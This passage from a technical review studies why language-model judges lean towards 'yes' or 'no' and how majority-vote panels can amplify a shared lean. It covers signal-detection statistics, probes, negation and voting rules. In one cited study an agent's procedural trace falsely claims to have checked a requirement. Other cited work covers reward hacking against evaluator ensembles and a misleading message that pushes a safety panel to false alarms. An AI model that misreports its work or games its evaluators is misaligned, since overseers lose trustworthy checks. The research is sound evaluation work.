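Like OSVerify, their remedy, MirageCheck, replaces a general verdict with a specific test. After the judge approves an answer, the model answers the question afresh and identifies a visible feature that would distinguish the two answers. The model then checks for that feature in a new call that includes neither answer, and the approval stands only if the observation supports the original. With MirageCheck, the judges accepted about 62% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, giving a d' of 0.57 and a c of −0.02. Most of the change was therefore in the threshold, with a smaller gain in the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. MirageCheck can withdraw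 approvals but never adds any, so some shift towards rejection was inevitable.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found a similar inclination in Gemma 3 27B when it judged whether its own trivia answers were correct. The model confirmed 98% of the correct answers and 68% of the wrong ones, with a d' of 1.67 and a c of −1.34. The question was asked in only one polarity, so the cause could be a yes-lean or leniency.

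Gemma's inclination to confirm answers looked weaker when the researchers wrote the wrong answers. For the most plausible of these, d' was 2.57 and c was −0.78. However, easier errors raise c even when the judge treats correct answers the same way. If Gemma had confirmed the same share of correct answers as before, the rise in d' alone would have moved c to about −0.89. Most of the difference can therefore be explained by Gemma's own mistakes being harder for it to recognise, without assuming that it was more lenient towards its own answers.

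### Longer accounts of the work

AI agents often deliver an answer with a procedural trace, an account of the steps they claim to have taken. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that a thorough-looking trace made judges less likely to approve the answer. Five judges accepted or rejected a right and a wrong restaurant recommendation for each of 19 requests. The customer reviews supplied as evidence always included one that showed why the wrong recommendation was wrong. The recommendations came with anything from no trace to a detailed walkthrough. In the most elaborate trace, the agent falsely claimed to have checked the requirement that the wrong recommendation violated.

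In the half of the trials where the reviews were not labelled with the restaurant they described, the judges rejected 39% of correct recommendations that came without a trace and 60% of those that came with a detailed one. Between these two conditions, c rose from +0.94 to +1.59 and d' from 2.42 to 2.66. Positive values of c again mean a lean towards rejection (Chen and colleagues use the opposite sign). Across all the trials, the judges caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of trace, including the one with the false claim. The judges had to return "accept" or "reject", so a preference for the word "yes" or "no" did not affect their verdicts.

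Chen and colleagues conclude that traces change the judge's threshold but not its ability. The rise in wrongful rejections is clear, but the evidence on ability is weaker. When a judge catches nearly every error, the difference between 99% and 100% changes d' a lot, so the test could easily miss a real change. The study also can't show whether a trace would conceal an error that the evidence did not expose.

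Part of the suspicion came from the missing labels, which the judges cited as a problem in about 60% of wrongful rejections in the unlabelled trials. Labelling the reviews eliminated this complaint and reduced wrongful rejections from 592 to 342. With the most elaborate trace, labels lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's wrongful rejection rate from 96% to 65%, still far above its 25% rate with labels and no trace.

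In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections, the judge objected that no review confirmed some requirement, treating "not shown" as "wrong". A strict search of a long proof carries the same risk, because each additional claim is another chance for the judge to find something unproven.

The effect was concentrated in the three open-weight judges. In the trials without labels, the rate of wrongful rejections by the two Claude Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% for one and from 26% to 37% for the other, and neither trend was statistically significant. The two groups of judges differ in developer, size and training, so the study can't show which of these made the Opus models less susceptible.

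## Where the lean comes from

At least four causes could make a judge favour "yes" or "no", and each would produce a different pattern of verdicts. One of the two words may appear more often in the training text. Post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, may reward agreeable or cautious replies. The model may handle negation badly, or it may fall back on one word when it doesn't know the answer.

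| Candidate cause | Expected direction | Where the lean should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | The same in all models with similar training text | On every kind of question, and already in the base model |
| Post-training | "Yes" from agreeableness, "no" from caution | Weakly or not at all in the base model |
| Weak handling of negation | None overall, if half the items are correct | Only as errors on negated questions or statements |
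| Fallback response | The same word whenever the model lacks the answer | Mostly on hard questions, and less when the prompt supplies the facts |

### From internal state to response

A model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, its final internal state, and computes from it a score for every word it could produce next. For a yes/no verdict, only two scores matter. Let h(x) be the final state for item x, and let u be the weights that produce the score for "yes" minus those that produce the score for "no". The margin between the two words is

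m(x) = u · h(x)

This is the log-odds of "yes" against "no". With no random sampling, the model says "yes" whenever m is above zero. If h̄ is the average state over all items, the margin splits into two parts:

m(x) = u · h̄ + u · (h(x) − h̄)

The part with h̄ alone is the same for every item, and the other part ranks the items. A large constant part can make the model give the same word every time, even if the ranking separates right from wrong well. Changing the constant part moves the criterion c without changing what the model represents about any item. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a fixed term for each label dominates the scores, and counters it with an offset fitted on separate items.

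Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an extreme case in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. They asked it whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Its margin for "yes" over "no" was still higher for a random valid conclusion than for a random invalid one 89% of the time. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, scored the valid conclusion higher 96% of the time.

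The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even the lowest margins were positive. Moving the threshold to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The examples reduced the offset to almost zero and largely preserved the ranking.

This case weakens the earlier test with obviously wrong answers. A judge that approves even absurd answers may be saying yes by reflex, but a judge that ranks the answers well would also approve them if its offset toward yes were large enough.

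Swapping the printed order of the options made no difference to Qwen3-0.6B. When Villuri and colleagues negated the question, the model still said "yes" to about 80% of the items (calculated from the published figures). It therefore leaned towards the word "yes" rather than applying a lenient standard of validity. It also seems to have misread the negation, because 32 of its 40 "no" responses were about invalid conclusions, for which the correct response was now "yes".

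The offset depends on the prompt as well as the model. Villuri and colleagues tested 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, using five models. Depending on the prompt, the same model could answer "yes" to everything or "no" to everything. Accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93, but the ranking of the items changed much less than accuracy did.

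### When the ranking itself is wrong

Laubrock compared probes with stated answers in six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions. For judging whether a person or an AI had written a text, the probes had a median d' of 1.35 on short chat messages and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The d' of the models' stated answers was often near zero and sometimes well below it.

In the test described earlier that varied the stated share of AI texts, the model gave nearly every text the same answer in many of the 72 comparisons, so c could change little. In the 14 comparisons without this problem, c changed reliably every time and d' only three times. These 14 comparisons support the idea of an offset more clearly than the averages over all 72 do.

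An offset moves every margin by the same amount, so it can't explain the negative d' of the Apertus base model on negated statements. The table gives the d' of the answers to these statements for all six models, before and after post-training. The probes reached the highest possible d', 4.54, in every base model.

| Model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
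| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Post-training greatly improved the four models whose answers had not used the information. The two Gemma results are less certain, because the base versions gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of about a quarter or less.

To see what the weak base models were responding to, Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to the negated ones. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, this probe ranked false negated statements above true ones. It had learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the "not". The models' answers may have relied on the same association, though Laubrock did not test this item by item. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate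 example dialogues, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

The link between an assessment and a response can also reverse when the response is a letter. When Villuri and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, its margins ranked the items almost perfectly backwards in one option order. An offset cannot correct a reversed ranking, so replacing "yes" and "no" with letters has its own risk.

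### Word frequency and post-training

Bhatt and Ivanova tested the frequency explanation by measuring how probable "yes" and "no" were without a question, then subtracting those values from the scores. If a general preference for one word caused the lean, this should have removed it. The correction removed only 56% of the average lean in one setting, and in another it reversed the lean and made it slightly larger. Villuri and colleagues used meaningless placeholder text to estimate the offset. Their correction raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B to only 56%, and the estimate varied widely with the placeholder.

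These results count against a general preference for the more frequent word. They don't rule out a preference for the word that is more frequent after each kind of question, which could be "yes" for some kinds and "no" for others. That could explain why leans change with the task, but testing it would require counts from the training text.

Post-training can't be the only source either, because some base models already lean. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations towards "yes", while the base version of Qwen3-4B had almost none. In the models that Bhatt and Ivanova tested, instruction tuning reduced the average lean by 0.04 to 0.17 on a scale where 1 means always giving the same word. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that Tjuatja and colleagues found that training on human preferences made models less sensitive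 to the wording changes that bias people, but more sensitive to other changes.

Training can nevertheless create a lean. In a further experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of whether a news text was AI-written. With correct labels, the model learned to recognise AI-written news but did worse than chance on chat messages, where the signs of AI authorship differ. It learned no valid rule from random labels, but its criterion varied from −1.10 to +2.33 across random seeds. The random labels favoured neither agreement nor caution, so a strong lean can arise by accident.

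Dong and colleagues found a similar contrast between two releases of Mistral-Small-24B. One had a bias against endorsing the use of a tool (+2.18 on the scale used earlier), and the other had a bias toward endorsing it (−1.10). The models are the same size, so size can't explain the difference, but we can't tell from this comparison which change in training does.

Post-training may also make models react more strongly to hints about the expected answer. In Laubrock's test, which told models what share of the texts were AI-written, an ideal observer's log-odds would have shifted by 2.77. The base models shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount, and five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. Part of the increase occurs because post-trained models give more extreme log-odds in general.

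None of these experiments varied how much training rewarded agreeable or cautious replies, so the popular idea that assistants say "yes" because developers train them to please still lacks a direct test.

### Attention heads that favour "No"

Yu and colleagues looked for the source of a no-lean in attention heads, the components that determine how strongly each position in a prompt draws on earlier ones. Their prompts told the model to answer "Yes" or "No" before presenting the question. If a later position gives attention A_yes and A_no to those two words, its contribution to a head's negative attention score is

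(A_yes + A_no) · log(A_no / A_yes)

The score adds up these contributions over all positions after the instruction. It is high for heads that attend strongly to the two words and favour "No". The total over all heads correlated at 0.36 to 0.63 with a model's confidence in "no". Between 74% and 80% of the 100 highest-scoring heads were the same across three kinds of reasoning task, so these heads seem to favour "No" whatever the question.

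The researchers then fine-tuned some of these heads on questions that the model had wrongly answered "no". One test was a judge's task, in which the model checked a proposed answer to a school mathematics problem. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B accepted 84% of correct answers instead of 34%, but its accuracy rose only from 53.7% to 54.5%. The published figures imply that fine-tuning replaced a no-lean (c of about +0.55) with a larger yes-lean (c of about −0.84) and hardly improved the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d' rose from 0.25 to 0.30).

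This doesn't prove that the heads caused the original lean, because every fine-tuning example had "Yes" as its answer, which would push any model toward answering "yes". Fine-tuning random heads worked less well, which is some evidence that the selected heads matter.

The score also does not predict which way different models lean. On the same mathematics task, Gemma 1.1 7B had a higher negative attention score than Mistral 7B (160 against 115), yet the published figures imply that Gemma answered "yes" about 80% of the time and Mistral about 16%.

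### "No" when the model does not know

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models fall back on "no". For each of four models, they sorted questions from seven datasets by whether the model had correct knowledge of the answer, had incorrect knowledge or responded that it didn't know. They then put each question in two formats, one requiring "yes" or "no" and the other a choice between two options with the same meanings. Their bias score is positive if the model leans more towards the negative answer in the yes/no format than in the other.

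The bias score was positive in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset when the models lacked the relevant knowledge. The bias was weaker when a model had an answer, even a wrong one. Supplying the relevant facts also reduced it.

Allowing Qwen2.5-7B to respond "Unanswerable" gave further evidence that it tends to answer "no" when it doesn't know. Among questions that it lacked the knowledge to answer and for which "yes" was right, 94% of its "no" responses changed to "Unanswerable", compared with 30% of its "yes" responses. People who guess on true/false items tend to answer "true" instead.

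Part of the effect comes from having to produce the word "No". When Song and colleagues kept the question but offered "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" as options, the tendency towards "no" usually fell in every model except Mistral. The attention heads don't seem to explain the effect of missing knowledge, though. In one of the three open-weight models, the average negative attention score was 5.88 when the model knew the answer and 5.71 when it didn't.

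If judges behave the same way, a judge that can't assess an answer will say "no" to both questions in a reversed pair. The study did not reverse its questions, so this prediction still needs testing.

### One cause or several

No single cause explains leans that change direction between model families and even between tasks. The frequency explanation has the weakest support. Misread negation explains some contradictory pairs and worse-than-chance rankings, but not an excess of "yes" or "no" on balanced items. There is good evidence that models fall back on "no" for hard factual questions, although the four models that Song and colleagues tested are now old. An offset explains how a model can represent the right verdict and still give the wrong response, but the cause of the offset seems to vary with the prompt and the details of training.

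Some of these causes could still push different judges the same way. If several models default to "no", they will all lean that way on questions that are hard for all of them. Their training data may also have the same gaps. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus and, in each, found or estimated more than 2,000 requests to judge whether a statement was true or false, but found none to judge whether a text was AI-written. Post-training improved both models' answers about negated statements and, on average, worsened their answers about authorship. However, models in the random-label runs started from the same base and learned from the same kind of data but ended up with opposite leans, which is a reason not to expect too much agreement.

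## What majority voting does to a shared lean

A panel gives the same item to several judges and combines their verdicts, usually by majority vote. Voting works well against mistakes that differ from judge to judge, because the judges who are right can outvote the one who is wrong. It works much less well against a shared lean, where most or all of the judges lean in the same direction. The panel can then be more one-sided than any of its judges.

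### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual case for panels rests on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. As *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, the theorem has two conditions. Each voter must be right with the same probability p, which must be above one half, and whether one voter is right must be independent of whether the others are. The probability that most of k voters are right is then

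P(majority right) = sum of C(k, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(k − i) over every i above k/2

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i voters out of k. This probability rises with each larger odd k and approaches 1. Nine independent judges who are each right 80% of the time give a majority that is right 98% of the time.

Overall accuracy is the wrong number to use for p because it can hide a low TNR. *Jury Theorems* describes a version of the theorem that applies the conditions to each state of the world separately, so a juror must be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when innocent. For a judge of answers, this means the TPR and the TNR must both be above 50%.

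The yes-leaning judge from the earlier example fails this test on "Is this answer correct?", with a TPR of 0.88 and a TNR of 0.48. If half the answers are correct, the judge is right 68% of the time. Given 0.68, the formula predicts that a majority vote of nine copies would be right 87% of the time, but it would be right only 72% of the time.

### Nine copies of the yes-leaning judge

Suppose that nine copies of this judge vote on "Is this answer correct?" and that, among correct answers and among incorrect ones, their mistakes are fully independent. The panel catches an incorrect answer if at least five copies reject it. The chance that exactly i of them do is

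C(9, i) · 0.48^i · 0.52^(9 − i)

For i from five to nine, this gives 23.5%, 14.4%, 5.7%, 1.3% and 0.1%, which add up to about 45%. By the same sum with 0.88 and 0.12, the panel passes 99.8% of correct answers.

| Number of copies | Correct answers passed | Incorrect answers caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 48% | 68% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 45% | 72% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 34% | 67% |
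| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

As the panel grows, the share of members who reject an incorrect answer approaches 48%, which is less than a majority. A panel of 101 therefore has lower balanced accuracy than one judge, even though every vote is independent. Jain and colleagues found true negative rates of up to roughly 0.25 for most of their judges. Nine copies of a judge with that rate catch only 5% of incorrect answers.

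Majority voting reduces a milder lean. If a judge says "yes" regardless of the answer on a share r of calls and is right 80% of the time on the rest, its TNR is 0.8 · (1 − r). Voting raises the TNR when it is above one half, which requires r to be below 37.5%, and lowers it when r is higher. The judge in the example, at 40%, is just past that limit. At r = 20%, the TNR is 0.64, and a majority vote of nine copies catches 81% of incorrect answers and passes 99% of correct ones.

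A TNR above 50% doesn't guarantee that voting will help either, because it is an average over easy and hard items. Suppose judges catch 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each judge then has a TNR of 60%. A majority of nine judges voting independently on each item catches nearly all the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones, so the panel's TNR is only 55%. *Jury Theorems* describes this as a tension between the conditions of independence and competence. Votes become independent only within narrow groups of similar cases, and in some of those groups most voters will be wrong.

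### Splitting the panel between two questions

Now suppose that five of the nine copies answer "Is this answer correct?" and four answer "Does this answer contain an error?", and that the developer converts each response to a verdict before counting. With a yes-lean, the five have a TPR of 0.88 and the four have a TPR of 0.48. A correct answer passes if at least five of the nine verdicts are "correct", which can happen in these ways:

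| Approvals among the five | Chance | Approvals needed among the four | Chance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52.8% | 0 | 100% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 36.0% | at least 1 | 92.7% | 33.4% |
| 3 | 9.8% | at least 2 | 65.7% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 1.3% | at least 3 | 28.3% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 4 | 5.3% | under 0.01% |

The products add up to 93%. For incorrect answers the rates swap, so the five catch an error 48% of the time and the four catch it 88%. The same calculation then gives 87%. The result is quite different if the copies have one of the other faults described earlier.

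| Fault in every copy | All nine on "Is it correct?": passed / caught | Five and four: passed / caught |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-lean | 99.8% / 45% | 93% / 87% |
| Leniency | 99.8% / 45% | 99.8% / 45% |
| Misread negation | 98% / 98% | 95% / 95% |

A lenient judge has the same rates on both questions, so splitting the panel changes nothing. If the only fault is misread negation, splitting worsens each rate by three points because four members now answer the negated question, which they sometimes misread.

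With a yes-lean, almost all of the gain comes from the change in threshold. The panel's criterion c moves from −1.50 to −0.18, while d' goes from 2.75 to 2.58. The gain grows with the size of the panel, though, because the average chance that a member is right is now 68% for either kind of answer (the mean of 88% and 48%). With 51 copies on one question and 50 on the other, the panel is right about each kind of answer more than 99.9% of the time, whereas 101 copies on a single question caught 34% of errors.

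The remaining gap between 93% and 87% arises because nine judges can't be split evenly between the two questions. Moving the extra judge to the reversed question would swap the two figures. If every judge said "yes" to everything, the five asked the original question would always outvote the four asked the reversed one, and the panel would approve every answer. The calculation also assumes that the two questions are true opposites and that the lean is equally strong on both.

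### Correlated errors are a separate problem

Most research on panels asks whether the members make their mistakes on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this with the effective number of votes:

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges with a ρ of 0.25 are equivalent to three independent judges, and Kohli's panel of nine was equivalent to about two.

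The formula comes from the variance of an average. Suppose judge j gives an answer the score q + b + e_j, where q is the answer's true quality, b is a lean that all the judges share, and e_j is that judge's own error, with mean zero and variance σ². The average of k scores is q + b plus the average of the errors, whose variance is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = σ² / k_eff

The lean b appears in neither the variance nor k_eff. Arbuzov (2026) says in *Decision System Engineering* that averaging leaves the common part of a bias unchanged. If b is one point and σ is two points, a single judge has a root-mean-square error of 2.2 points. Nine independent judges reduce it to 1.2, and no number of judges can bring it below one. As judges are added, their average score becomes more stable, which makes the panel look more reliable than it is.

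Averaging at least leaves the lean at its original size. Majority voting on yes/no verdicts can enlarge it, as the panel of 101 shows, and correlated errors actually limit that damage. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model each vote as a hidden score that is partly common to all members. As the correlation between these scores approaches 1, a panel of any fixed size behaves like a single judge. With a correlation of ρ below 1, an unlimited panel is right with probability

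Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is one member's probability of being right on that kind of answer. For ρ = 0.5 and the judge in the example, the panel passes 95% of correct answers and catches 47% of incorrect ones. Without correlation, it would pass all the correct answers and catch none of the incorrect ones.

The opposite case is a panel with no lean whose members all fail on the same items. If nine copies of a judge with both rates at 0.80 make identical mistakes, k_eff is 1 and the panel's rates are also 0.80. Voting doesn't improve on a single judge here, but the verdicts still have no lean.

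Researchers often compute ρ over correct and incorrect items together, as Kohli does, which can mix up the two problems. On a test set that is half correct, each yes-leaning copy errs on 32% of items. Two copies err together on 14.2% (the average of 0.12² and 0.52²), whereas independence across the whole set would give 10.2% (0.32²). That difference corresponds to a ρ of 0.18, so nine copies appear to be worth 3.6 votes even though their mistakes are independent within each kind of answer. A panel that leaned equally towards "incorrect" would have the same k_eff, so k_eff can't show the direction of a lean.

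Kohli's other measure compares a panel's accuracy with the accuracy expected if its judges voted independently. It calculates that benchmark from each judge's error rates on each class of item, so a shared lean lowers both the benchmark and the panel's accuracy, leaving no gap between them. Hu and Qu (2026) report an example in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*. A misleading message raised the average member's false-alarm rate to 87.5% and the panel's to 100%, exactly the rate expected from independent voting.

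### What the votes cannot reveal

If nine judges all score an answer at about eight out of ten, the answer may deserve eight, or it may deserve six and every judge may be adding two. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the scores alone cannot distinguish these cases. If the answer's true quality were higher by any amount h and every judge's error were lower by h, each score would stay the same. The disagreement among the judges would too, because it depends only on the differences between their scores. The proof concerns shared errors that vary between responses, such as overrating long ones, but the same algebra applies to a constant lean. Determining whether judges who agree are right or share an error therefore requires an outside reference, such as known right answers, or extra assumptions about how the judges err.

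The problem is just as severe for yes/no votes. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if judges' errors can depend on one another in any way, a set of votes is compatible with any true share of correct answers from 0% to 100%. This is because the votes might follow the same pattern for correct and incorrect answers, and so carry no information about which are correct. Assuming that correct answers get at least as many approvals as incorrect ones doesn't help, because both could still get the same number.

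Labelled items do help, even if they give only minimum values for the two rates. Suppose the members approve 70% of answers on average, and tests on labelled items show a TPR of at least 0.88 and a TNR of at least 0.48. Chen and colleagues' bounds then put the true share of correct answers between 37.5% and 79.5%. If the rates are exactly 0.88 and 0.48, the share is 50%.

The alternative is to assume that the judges' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. Aßfalg and Erdfelder (2011), in *CAML*, use this assumption to estimate how competent informants are, and how readily they say "yes", without an answer key. Their two parameters are the P_c and P₊ that Thakur and colleagues later used for judges. For nine copies of the yes-leaning judge, the number of approvals per answer would cluster around 7.9 for correct answers and 4.7 for incorrect ones. Dividing 4.7 by nine gives the share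 of incorrect answers that each copy approves, about 52%. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) does something similar for three or more different classifiers, provided that most are better than chance.

The method depends heavily on this assumption. If all the judges share a blind spot, an incorrect answer that falls into it gets eight or nine approvals and joins the upper cluster, which the method counts as correct. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested the approach on ten repeated ratings from each of seven models. In all 42 settings, the method's 95% interval for the share of wrong answers accepted did not contain the value from human labels.

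### What a reversed pair adds

Asking the panel both a question and its reverse recovers part of the missing information without labels. A yes-lean shows up as a difference between the verdicts on the two questions, as it does with a single judge, even if every panel member has it. Leniency remains in the average of the two verdicts, where it can't be separated from the quality of the answers.

The same limit applies when judges compare two responses. *BayesJudge* (2026) proves that showing the responses in both orders separates position bias from real preference, while a single order confounds them. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that a judge's own data can identify position bias but not its other biases towards particular items. For example, Arbuzov notes that a judge that prefers longer responses still prefers them when their order is swapped.

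In the running example, with half the answers correct, a panel of lenient copies casts 70% of its votes for "correct" under both questions. A panel with no lean and rates of 0.80 and 0.80 would do the same if 83% of the answers were correct. Someone who saw only these shares could not tell whether the panel was lenient or more of the answers were correct.

### Which verdict needs the larger share

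A developer who worries about wrong approvals may require more than a simple majority, for example seven approvals out of nine. Dietrich and List (2004) show in *Judgment aggregation by quota rules* that a panel of n members always returns exactly one of two opposite verdicts only if the vote thresholds for the two verdicts add up to n + 1. If "correct" needs seven votes out of nine, "incorrect" therefore needs only three. Requiring seven for both would leave the panel without a verdict whenever it split six to three.

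A panel treats the two verdicts alike only if it has an odd number of members and decides by simple majority, as when either verdict needs five votes out of nine. An even-sized panel favors whichever verdict a tie produces. The six-member panel that Hu and Qu used flags a text when at least four members call it unsafe, so a tie counts as "safe".

This asymmetry exists even when the judges have no lean. Suppose nine independent judges each pass 80% of correct answers and catch 80% of incorrect ones, and a verdict of "correct" requires seven votes. The panel then passes 74% of correct answers and catches more than 99.9% of incorrect ones. If the developer reverses the question but still requires seven "yes" votes, a verdict of "incorrect" now needs seven votes, and the panel passes more than 99.9% of correct answers but catches only 74% of incorrect ones. The counting rule alone creates this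 apparent lean towards whichever verdict "no" stands for. Defining the threshold by verdict instead of by response keeps the percentages the same when the question is reversed.

An asymmetric voting rule can also offset a lean. The table shows results for nine independent copies of the 0.88/0.48 judge, all answering "Is this answer correct?"

| Approvals required | Correct answers passed | Incorrect answers caught |
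|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.8% | 45% |
| 6 | 98% | 71% |
| 7 | 92% | 89% |
| 8 | 70% | 97% |
| 9 | 32% | 99.7% |

Requiring seven approvals works about as well as splitting the panel between two questions, whether the fault is a yes-lean or leniency. But the developer has to know the judges' error rates to choose the number, and the best choice depends on how serious each mistake is. Li and Hai score a rule by the share of good items it rejects plus κ times the share of bad items it accepts. κ is the odds that an item is bad, multiplied by how many times worse it is to accept a bad item than to reject a good one. If the two mistakes are equally serious and half the answers are correct, κ is 1 and seven approvals is best. If 92.5% of the answers are correct instead, κ falls to 0.08 and six is best.

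A threshold chosen for one polarity may fail badly on the other. If the copies are lenient, the rule of seven still passes 92% of correct answers when the panel switches to "Does this answer contain an error?". If the copies have a yes-lean, each copy's TPR drops to 0.48, and the same rule passes only 7% of correct answers.

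## Whether different models lean the same way

Majority voting enlarges a lean only when most members of the panel share it. Judges from different companies often make the same mistakes, and on some tasks nearly all of them approve too often. The evidence that they share a preference for "yes" is much weaker. The main studies of panels did not reverse the question, and in other studies that did, some models leaned toward "yes" and others toward "no".

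### Fourteen judges that miss the same errors

Jain and colleagues had 14 models each write feedback on the 366 student programs and then judge the feedback from all 14. Human labels cover the feedback from six of the models, with 5,520 valid comments and 453 invalid ones. Most judges had the high TPR and low TNR described earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks like an exception because it had a different threshold for calling a comment valid, but it told good comments from bad ones about as well as a typical judge. Its rates give a d' of 1.07, and the near-typical rates used earlier (96% and 24%) give 1.04.

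A majority vote, which passed a comment if at least eight of the 14 judges called it valid, had a TNR of only 19.2%. The judges' mistakes overlapped heavily, which limited the damage from voting. If each judge had caught 25% of the invalid comments independently, the majority would have caught about 4%. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges. With independent mistakes, 2% would have got past them all if each judge had a TNR of 25%, and 10% if each had a TNR of 15%.

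Jain and colleagues got a better result by rejecting a comment whenever four judges called it invalid.

| Judge or rule | TPR | TNR | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge with near-typical rates | 96% | 24% | 1.04 | −1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 1.07 | −0.45 |
| All 14 judges, four votes reject | 95.5% | 30.9% | 1.20 | −1.10 |

By this measure, 14 judges together were only slightly better than one at telling valid comments from invalid ones. The researchers chose the four-vote rule for a different purpose, to estimate what share of each writer's feedback was valid. Its largest error for any of the six writers was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for majority voting. Before the researchers repaired badly formatted verdicts, the largest error for majority voting was 14.8 points. The four-vote estimate is accurate partly because the rule wrongly rejects about 4% of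 all comments and wrongly accepts about 5%, and these mistakes nearly cancel. The panel still accepts 69% of the invalid comments.

Their most accurate method was a regression built on the formula given earlier for the share of answers a judge approves. It fits 42 unknowns (each writer's share of valid comments and each judge's TPR and TNR) to the approval rates of all 196 combinations of writer and judge. A penalty keeps the estimates close to the human-labelled values where those exist, with the most weight on the TNR. Without any labels, the error reached 15.8 points, because the votes of lenient judges look much like the votes of accurate judges on good feedback. With labels for five writers, the maximum error on the remaining one averaged 1.2 points across six tests. This average isn't strictly comparable with the 2.8, which is the worst of six errors.

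These results don't show acquiescence, because the judges labelled each comment "valid" or "invalid" and nobody asked them the reversed question. All 14 judges also used the same prompt, which attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, though it warned that the feedback might be invalid. The prompt listed "valid" before "invalid" and included a worked example of a comment classified as "valid". Any of these features could have pushed all the judges towards approval. The study shows that the judges leaned in the same direction, but not whether they favoured the word "valid", favoured the option listed first or applied a generous standard.

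### What two models accept together

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, came closer to testing a shared yes-lean, because they used pairs of opposed claims. They gave 15 open-weight models, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, a claim followed by "Is this claim true?" and read off the probability of "Yes". When two models both accept the same false claim, they call it false agreement. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, then

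false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

A shared lean towards "yes" raises p₁ and p₂. A shared misconception raises ρ as well.

Calculating false agreement requires labels, but pairs of opposed claims give a lower bound on it without them. A model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72 must be wrong about one of them. In the paper's example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten, so false agreement is 10%. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim. The consistency floor, the share of pairs in which both models accept both claims, is therefore 6%. Counting these pairs doesn't require knowing which number is larger.

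The check misses the other four errors. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, each model is consistent and the two agree, just as they would if both were right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no statistic computed from the unlabelled verdicts can reveal such errors without further assumptions. The same verdicts would be correct if the other claim were the true one. A judge trained to answer opposed claims consistently could therefore have a floor near zero and still share many errors with another judge.

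At the models' own thresholds, an average of 30.2% of false claims were accepted by both models in a pair. Gorbett and colleagues then raised each model's threshold until it accepted claims only as often as a probe trained on its internal activity did. The share of false claims accepted by both models fell to 13.3%, so more than half of the original figure depended on the models' excess "yes" answers.

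One yes-leaning model in each pair could not have caused this, because two models can't both accept false claims more often than the less accepting model does. In just over half of the comparisons, the two models' acceptance rates for false claims added up to more than 100%, so both must have accepted some of the same false claims, even without a shared misconception. The surplus of yes verdicts was therefore common among these models, at least with this prompt.

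Accepting both of two opposed claims is acquiescence as Krosnick defines it, so this is the best evidence for a shared tilt. But the question was always "Is this claim true?", so the results can't distinguish a preference for the word "yes" from a general readiness to believe claims. Two independent copies of the yes-leaning judge from the earlier example would both accept 27% of false claims and have a floor of 21%, and so would two copies of the lenient judge. The setting also differed from ordinary judging because the models gave one word without reasoning, several were base models, and none was grading another model's answer.

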